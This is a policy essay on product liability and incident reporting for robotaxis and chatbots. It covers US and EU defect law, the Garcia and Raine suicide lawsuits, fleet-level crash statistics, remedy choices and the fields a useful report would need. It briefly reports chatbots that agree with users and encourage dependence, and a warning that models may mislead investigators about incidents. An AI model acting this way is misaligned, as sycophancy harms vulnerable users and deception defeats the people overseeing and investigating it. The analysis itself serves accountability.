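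CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations before they can return to freeways. A good average crash rate will not be enough, because Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is weak evidence of how its cars handle construction zones, which make up a tiny share of its miles.

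### Shared defects, faulty units and modifications

US product liability law separates a manufacturing defect, where one unit departs from its intended design, from a design defect, which every unit shares. A robotaxi with a cracked sensor has a manufacturing defect. A model version that tends to validate delusions would have a design defect if a court agreed that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Plaintiffs usually show this by comparing designs, so evidence about versions and configurations is directly relevant to the claim.

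The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. It defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, rather than using the American categories. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of intended users and any recall. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

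A European claimant may not have to prove that their own copy of a product was defective. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific's pacemakers and defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that if devices in a series have a potential defect, a court can treat every device in the series as defective. The reasoning depended partly on how dangerous such a device is when it fails, so it may not carry over to every chatbot. But the idea of a series fits model copies with identical weights even better than it fits pacemakers.

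Operators can also become liable, because under the directive a business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability. Where no other safety rule sets the threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates or increases a risk. Fine-tuning a tutoring model into a companion could qualify, but a persona prompt that the developer had expected and tested probably would not.

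A business that changes a product can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part the change did not affect. The maker of a component has a similar defence if the fault lies in the design of the product that contains it. A developer and an operator who blame each other would therefore have good reason to run the same conversation with each version and each configuration.

US courts have begun to make similar distinctions in chatbot cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced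 no verdict on whether the design was defective.

The parents of a 16-year-old targeted a model more directly in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which they filed in California in August 2025. They allege that GPT-4o's design, including its memory and its tendency to agree with users, encouraged dependence and contributed to their son's suicide. The name "GPT-4o" only loosely describes what they say was defective, because the model went through several sets of weights and memory is part of the product around them. The parents must also connect the design to one death, and the probability of causation is hard to establish from group figures alone.

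### Should a court judge the whole fleet?

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that courts should judge an automated car's design by the driving performance of its whole fleet. Human drivers differ, so it makes sense to ask whether a particular driver was careless on a given occasion. Cars with the same operating system drive the same way and learn from shared experience, which makes the fleet more like one very experienced driver. Even a well-designed system will crash sometimes, so a single crash is poor evidence of a bad design.

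On Geistfeld's view, a manufacturer should not be liable merely because a properly working car crashed, provided the system performed well enough in testing compared with conventional cars and the manufacturer warned buyers of the remaining risk. It would still be liable for broken hardware and programming errors. This approach has the merit of using the most informative evidence about the design and of protecting a manufacturer from repeatedly losing lawsuits over a system that has saved many lives.

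An average can hide a fault that was easy to fix. Suppose a fleet has 70 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 370, and a one-line change would have prevented 10 of the 70. The fleet easily beats the human benchmark, but the people hurt in those 10 crashes have a good argument that a safer design was available. For them, the relevant comparison is with the same fleet after the change. Geistfeld, who would keep liability for programming errors, could answer that some such faults are errors of that kind, but it is not always clear whether a fault is a programming error or a poor design choice. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came from two features that each seem to have had a sensible purpose.

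A record of 271 million miles covers many software releases. The release that passed school buses had been in wide use for only about a week before the first known event, so miles driven on earlier releases were weak evidence about its behaviour.

Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen would instead hold a "computer driver" to the duty of care that a human driver owes in the same situation. An injured person would not need to analyse the software or the fleet's statistics, which would make a claim simpler and cheaper. This approach suits a case where the car ran a red light, but is less suitable when the car made a mistake that no human would make, or avoided ten crashes that a human would have had.

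The fleet rate seems most useful for deciding whether a system should be on the road, and least useful for deciding whether one avoidable fault was acceptable. Geistfeld's approach is harder to apply to chatbots because there is no agreed human benchmark and developers publish little about exposure.

### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on where the harm rate is high.

| Where the rate is high | Remedy | Example |
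|---|---|---|
| One version, in most configurations | Withdraw the version | OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o |
| One prompt, tool or permission | Change the configuration | xAI removed old instructions from Grok |
| One kind of use | Limit that use | California barred Waymo from freeways |
| One group of users | Protect that group | OpenAI gives stronger protections to users it estimates are under 18 |

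Too broad a remedy can do harm. In the earlier invented example, the new model version was safer with a plain prompt but more harmful with a companion persona. With 90% of traffic plain, the old version caused 13 harms per 100,000 conversations overall and the new one 10.5. Using the new version for plain prompts and keeping the old one for companions would beat both:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5

If a regulator saw only the companion apps' results and ordered the developer to withdraw the new version, the total would rise from 10.5 to 13. A remedy can also be too narrow, since removing one bad prompt does little if the model's weights respond badly to hundreds of similar prompts.

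When harm is severe and its cause is unknown, it often makes sense to limit use first and narrow the remedy later. Waymo did roughly this in May 2026, when it stopped freeway driving until it could find the causes.

### What a usable report would contain

To turn incident reports into rates, regulators would also need a regular exposure return from each company, with the same categories as the reports.

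| Field | In each incident report | In the monthly exposure return |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and hour | Month |
| Version | Identifier of the weights that produced the output | Exposure for each version |
| Configuration | Code for the prompt, tools, permissions and filters | Exposure for each code |
| Kind of use | For example, companionship or freeway driving | Exposure for each kind |
| User group | Age band, if known | Exposure for each band |
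| Event | Standard definition and severity | The unit of exposure |
| Detection | Complaint, filter, audit or news report | Share of traffic the company checks |
| Duplicates | A code shared by all reports of one event | Not needed |

The version field has to identify the model that replied, because a router may have sent the conversation to a different one. The details should come from logs that the surrounding software keeps, not from the model's own account. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators.

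Privacy is the most serious objection. A report of a suicide that gives the date, the town and the person's age could identify the person even without a name. Calculating a rate doesn't require the town or the transcript, and a regulator could hold the detailed records and publish only totals. Detection would still be a problem, because a company can count conversations about self-harm only by scanning private conversations, and some users may stop confiding in a chatbot if they know about the scanning. Scanning a random sample would reduce the intrusion but miss most rare events.

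Trade secrets are a weaker objection to the exposure return than to the incident reports. Companies may reasonably want to hide their prompts, but a code computed from each prompt would let an analyst group identical configurations without reading the prompts. Changing even a comma would change the code, so the report would also need a broad label, such as "companion persona", to group similar prompts. A developer that wants to hide its total traffic could publish only shares of use. Security flaws need more care. Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that sharing information about security flaws can create risk, while sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning.

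How much work reporting takes depends on what a rule requires. California dropped its disengagement reports partly because they led companies to report too many routine events, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. An exposure return takes much less work because it contains a few totals for each category, and a developer that bills operators for their use already holds most of the data. With shared codes, small operators could leave the developer to supply the exposure totals.

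Penalties can also make the data worse, because a company that expects a fine for each report has a reason not to look for incidents. Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. US aviation separates the two by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a confidential system for voluntary reports. Reporting in such an industry can become nearly complete. A longer version of the paper (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the regulator's database, with at least ten other systems supplementing the main one. At that level, under-reporting would lower a measured rate by only 9%, and an analyst could correct for it.
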